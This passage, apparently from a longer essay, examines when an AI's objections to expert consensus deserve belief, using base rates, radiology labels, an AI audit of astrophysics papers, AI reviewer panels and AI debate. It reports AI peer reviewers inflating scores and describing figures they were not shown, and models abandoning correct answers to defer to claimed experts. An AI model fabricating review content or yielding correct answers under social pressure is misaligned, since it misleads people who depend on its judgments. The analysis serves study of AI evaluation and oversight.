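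A majority label can hide disagreement among the people behind it, as in Kucharski's example of the Reddit comments. *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on chest X-rays. Five radiologists labelled each of 500 X-rays, and the majority's answer counted as correct. Three other radiologists matched that answer about 95% of the time when all five had agreed, but only 63% when the five had split three to two. A coin toss would score 50% on the split X-rays, so a weak model can look nearly as good as a radiologist on them.

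For example, radiologists were much better than three leading models at spotting devices such as tubes and pacemakers when the five labellers agreed. When the labellers disagreed, the models did slightly better. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. This helps when comparing a model with ordinary experts, but it doesn't protect against a shared error, which is most likely to be among the unanimous cases, where the labels look most reliable.

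### Beating a physician and beating medicine

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its AI system MAI-DxO, which it describes in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83% of the time, while the physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

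This is strong evidence that the AI diagnoses such cases better than a generalist working alone. But specialists had already diagnosed each patient, usually with the help of a biopsy or another decisive test, and the AI earned points by matching the diagnosis published in the journal. If the published diagnosis in a 1970 ulcer case had been excess stomach acid, an AI that answered bacteria would have lost the point.

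The 36% also measures individual physicians. Suppose ten physicians each diagnose 36% of cases correctly, their successes are independent, and no two of them ever make the same wrong diagnosis. In 92% of cases at least two will agree on the right answer, so their most common answer would be right more often than the AI. Real physicians find the same cases hard and are misled by the same symptoms, so a real panel would do worse, but we can't work out how much worse from the two percentages.

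### Why most objections could be wrong

Even a very accurate AI will usually be wrong when it disagrees with experts who are rarely wrong. Suppose a field accepts 10,000 claims, 100 of which are false, and an AI that checks them all objects to 80% of the false claims and 2% of the true ones. It would raise 80 correct objections and 198 mistaken ones.

| | Claims | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 100 | 80 |
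| Sound claims | 9,900 | 198 |
| All | 10,000 | 278 |

Of the 278 objections, 80 (29%) are right, so someone who simply believes the AI when it objects will usually be mistaken. But an objection raises the chance that a claim is false from 1% to 29%, which makes these 278 claims a good place to start looking for errors.

Making the AI better at finding errors would hardly change the share of its objections that are right. If it caught 99% of the false claims, 33% of its objections would be right. If it instead objected to only 0.2% of the sound claims, 80% would be right. The share depends as much on how common false claims are in the field as on the AI. With the original AI, 82% of objections would be right in a field where one claim in ten is false, and 4% where one in a thousand is.

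AI has recently improved fastest at catching errors. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested AI systems on papers that evaluate public policies. On papers with a single error, the best systems' detection rate rose from around 30% to 99% in the eighteen months to July 2026. This rate doesn't measure how many of a system's objections were valid, so the researchers measured that separately, with an older model. Results also depend on the task. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), models acting as general peer reviewers missed verified errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not been shown.

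Experienced scientists do the same arithmetic informally. In 2026 *Nature* published a paper arguing that matter is spread less evenly through the universe than cosmologists believe. The cosmologist Till Sawala told Howlett (2026), in *Physicist says splashy new cosmology study made ‘elemental’ mistake*, that the result was either one of the decade's most important or wrong, and his instinct was that it was wrong. Within about two weeks, a new paper argued that the result was wrong. Sawala's instinct is a sensible starting point, but he would have doubted a correct result just as strongly.

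### 872 alleged errors in astrophysics

In November 2026, the physicist and entrepreneur Casey Handmer announced that an audit using the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. Handmer wrote that many papers had cited the mistaken claims and that most of the errors remained uncorrected.

Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, replied in *In defense of astrophysics* (2026) that many of the alleged errors were the AI's own. He also pointed out that the audit's headline figure of 50,000 papers refers to a shallow screening for things like plagiarism and retractions, which found very little. The 872 errors came from a closer look at 659 papers, including the 200 most cited.

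Durrett asked Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist, to examine a few entries on papers that Torrey knew. The first concerned a 2015 paper on how the amount of heavy elements in galaxies depends on their mass. Astronomers estimate this amount from a galaxy's light with a conversion formula, and different formulas give different results. According to the audit, the paper's simulations matched observations only because the paper mixed formulas for different periods of the universe's history. Torrey thought the claim of a match was perhaps generous but had evidence behind it, and that the audit relied too heavily on one formula that astronomers avoid using alone. He had co-written a paper critical of the claim, so he was not simply defending it.

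Some points also favor Handmer. The list is public and names each paper, so anyone can check it. Torrey looked at only a few of the 872 entries and chose papers he knew, so his sample is weak evidence about the rest. AI systems do find real errors in the literature, some of them decades old, as Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reports. Some entries should also be easier to settle than the first. The allegation in the fourth is that a method for simulating exploding stars does not conserve momentum exactly, although its inventors claim it does. Algebra or a small simulation could test that.

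However, the number is a reason for doubt, because it amounts to 1.3 major errors per paper. If each paper makes 50 claims and the AI wrongly objects to 2% of the sound ones, it will produce about 650 false alarms from 659 papers, even if the papers contain no errors.

An audit's result also depends on what counts as "major". Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) describes an AI search for counterexamples to statements in 656 mathematics papers. The search found flaws in 64% of the papers, but most were gaps in wording or easily repaired mistakes, and only 6% of the papers had a central claim that needed reworking. An auditor could truthfully report either figure. Among 137 papers posted in August and September 2026, the 6% had fallen to 1.5%, though that is just two papers. Perhaps it fell because many mathematicians now run drafts through an AI before posting them.

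AI objections in mathematics seem to be right more often. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen published papers. It reported a mistake in five of them, including one of his own, and he confirmed all five. This is a small sample, and a system whose objections are right only 55% of the time would still get five out of five about one time in twenty. But a mathematician can usually settle such an objection by checking one step, while Torrey had to weigh what astronomers know about several conversion formulas.

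Specialists could settle the astrophysics dispute by judging 50 of the 872 entries, drawn at random and mixed with some invented objections to sound claims. They wouldn't be told which objections were invented. If 15 of the 50 entries proved right, the full list would probably contain between 150 and 375 real errors. Finding that many would be valuable even though most of the entries would be wrong.

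### Does it help if several AIs agree?

A second AI could screen the first one's objections. Suppose it checks all 278 from the earlier example and confirms 80% of the right ones. Its usefulness depends on how many of the wrong ones it also confirms.

| Second AI | Right objections left | Wrong objections left | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes independent mistakes (confirms 2% of the wrong ones) | 64 | 4 | 94% |
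| Confirms half of the wrong ones | 64 | 99 | 39% |
| Exact copy of the first | 80 | 198 | 29% |

The first row is too optimistic because different models often make the same mistakes, as did the nine judges that were worth about two independent ones. Researchers can measure how far off it is by giving both models claims known to be sound and counting how often both wrongly flag the same claim.

Yuxiang Wei and colleagues studied a panel of this kind in December 2026. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), they had eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences. The panel agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. Together, the eight reviews still did not mention 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified. When the models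 read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

The researchers then had nine AI systems decide whether to accept each paper. The nine unanimously contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of the papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. Their agreement therefore depended partly on which reviews they had all read, so misleading reviews could lead them all to the same wrong decision.

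But the study has the answer-key problem too. It measures agreement with human reviewers, and in its main count of missed weaknesses, the AIs get no credit for flaws that only they noticed. The conference may have misjudged some of the papers on which nine AIs contradicted it.

*Position*, a conference paper that argues against automating peer review, compared AI and human reviews and found the same excessive agreement, both on a single paper and across different papers. AI reviewers also gave higher scores to papers that a language model had rewritten. Human reviewers may be becoming less independent too. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that reviews of the same paper now overlap more in content, not only in wording, though it could not establish that reviewers' use of AI caused this.

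### When the AI gives way to the experts

An AI may also work out the right answer and then abandon it when told that experts disagree. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions on reading comprehension, reasoning and morality. They told the models that up to nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer, but included no reasons for it. That answer was wrong half the time.

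| When nine others all gave the wrong answer | Model agreed with nine experts | Model agreed with nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 37% | 16% |
| Reasoning | 39% | 16% |
| Moral judgment | 64% | 39% |

These figures include questions that the models would have got wrong anyway. On reading comprehension, the models were wrong only 10–12% of the time when they saw no outside opinions, so they must have given up a correct answer on roughly a quarter of the questions where the experts were wrong. Nine friends had about as little influence as nine language models.

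In a second experiment, one expert and one language model disagreed. The models seldom changed their answers, but on the reading questions, 91% of the changes were towards the expert's answer.

Such deference is reasonable, since nine real experts who agree are usually right, and the models had no evidence that these were right only half the time. But it removes the dissent needed to correct an error the experts share. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that models defer more often when the person endorsing an answer is more senior. On medical questions, one model became more confident in a wrong answer when a board-certified physician endorsed it. Models trained to reason at length were about as susceptible as others.

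Newer models vary widely in how they respond when an expert disagrees with them. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), GPT-5.6-terra switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 28 of 250 trials, and from wrong to right in 6. Claude Opus 4.8 made 3 harmful switches and 4 helpful ones in 249 trials. A model that starts out mostly right has more right answers to lose, so harmful switches will tend to outnumber helpful ones even if it switches at random. And a model that rarely switches may just keep its first answer whether or not the expert is right, without being especially good at telling the difference.

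Developers can limit the AI's deference to experts by recording its answer before showing it the experts' opinions. This can't remove the deference it learned in training, which may have included textbooks that state the consensus.

### Testing a single objection

If an AI has raised one of the 278 objections, it has a 29% chance of being right. One good test is to ask it to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run. If the predicted result has a 70% chance of occurring when the AI is right and a 10% chance when the experts are right, seeing that result raises the AI's chance of being right from 29% to 74%. A second, independent success of the same kind raises it to 95%.

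Testing predictions works only where the AI and the experts expect different results and the result arrives in time to be useful. Somebody also has to record every prediction beforehand and score all of them, as forecasting sites do. Otherwise an AI could make a hundred daring predictions and its developers could publicise the five that came true. A successful prediction may also support several theories, as with Lorentz's ether theory and Einstein's relativity.

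A formal proof can show that an AI is right without new data or the experts' agreement, but proofs can settle few disputes outside mathematics and computing. An AI's proof is only a claim until a proof checker or a careful reader has verified it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on unsolved mathematical problems, and Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them for errors within 24 hours.

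When nobody can write a proof, researchers can still test whether the AI's objections are consistent. They can show it the same evidence several times, sometimes presenting a claim as the consensus and sometimes as a challenge to it. If the AI objects to the claim only when it is called the consensus, it is reacting to the label. Researchers can also check whether the AI's argument would rule out claims that everyone has good reason to accept. If its argument against one conversion formula for galaxies applies equally to every measurement in astronomy, the argument is probably flawed.

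Passing such tests is weak evidence, because errors can be consistent. In one problem that Ansari and colleagues examined, a projectile explodes in flight and the question is where the pieces land. All four of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts used the rule that the centre of mass stays on its original path. The rule is correct at any one moment, but the pieces can land at different times, so it doesn't directly apply to their landing positions. Asking a fifth time would probably have produced the same mistake. A model that reports what people would believe, like the human simulator, could also be perfectly consistent.

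### The record on earlier disputes

If an AI has usually been right when it disagreed with experts, its next objection deserves more attention. Twenty resolved disputes would be enough to notice a large difference in how often an AI is right. An AI whose objections are right 29% of the time would win about 6 of the 20, and would have less than a 1% chance of winning 12 or more.

Finding 20 fair cases is difficult. Modern models' training data includes how the old disputes ended, and models trained only on old texts are too weak to substitute for them. Researchers could start now by recording a current model's objections to expert views, each with a date and a probability, then grading them as the disputes end. But by the time enough of them have ended, developers will have replaced the model several times, so the results will apply to an older model than the one in use.

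The disputes that end soonest are also not typical. Checking a calculation may take an afternoon, while a disagreement about the causes of a disease may take decades, and an AI that excels at the first kind may be poor at the second. Someone also has to decide when a dispute is over and who won, and if the experts decide by consensus, the record will include any errors they share. In 1950, for example, experts agreed that humans have 48 chromosomes, so an AI that gave the correct number, 46, would have been marked wrong.

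### Debate before a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge who knows less than they do. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose, because the opponent can keep challenging its weakest point until the dispute is about something the judge can check. For example, an AI that says the appraisers' table is wrong might cite a letter stating that the table was designed for a heavier breed. If its opponent denies this, the judge needs to read only one sentence of the letter.

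Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could quote passages, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

Those judges had no reason to favour either answer, but a judge who shares the experts' error starts out convinced of the wrong one. Suppose a biologist in 1950 is 99.9% sure that humans have 48 chromosomes, and hears an argument that is 50 times as likely to be available if the number is 46 as if it is 48. The biologist should still be about 95% sure of 48, and would reasonably rule for the wrong side.

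The judge could instead rule on narrower questions, such as how many chromosomes are visible in a photograph, without knowing which side the answer helps. The organisers could also choose a judge from another field, who is less attached to the consensus but easier to mislead with technical arguments. An AI judge might defer to the experts as soon as one debater mentions that nine of them agree, so it should see their evidence without being told their titles or how many of them there are.

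Debate also fails if neither debater knows the decisive argument. Two copies of one model may overlook the same flaw, just as KataGo did not learn to defend its rings by playing against itself. If the decisive fact is missing from everything the debaters have read, they can at most agree on what to measure. In a debate about the appraisers' table, they might establish that weighing 32 oxen would settle the matter, but someone would still have to do the weighing.
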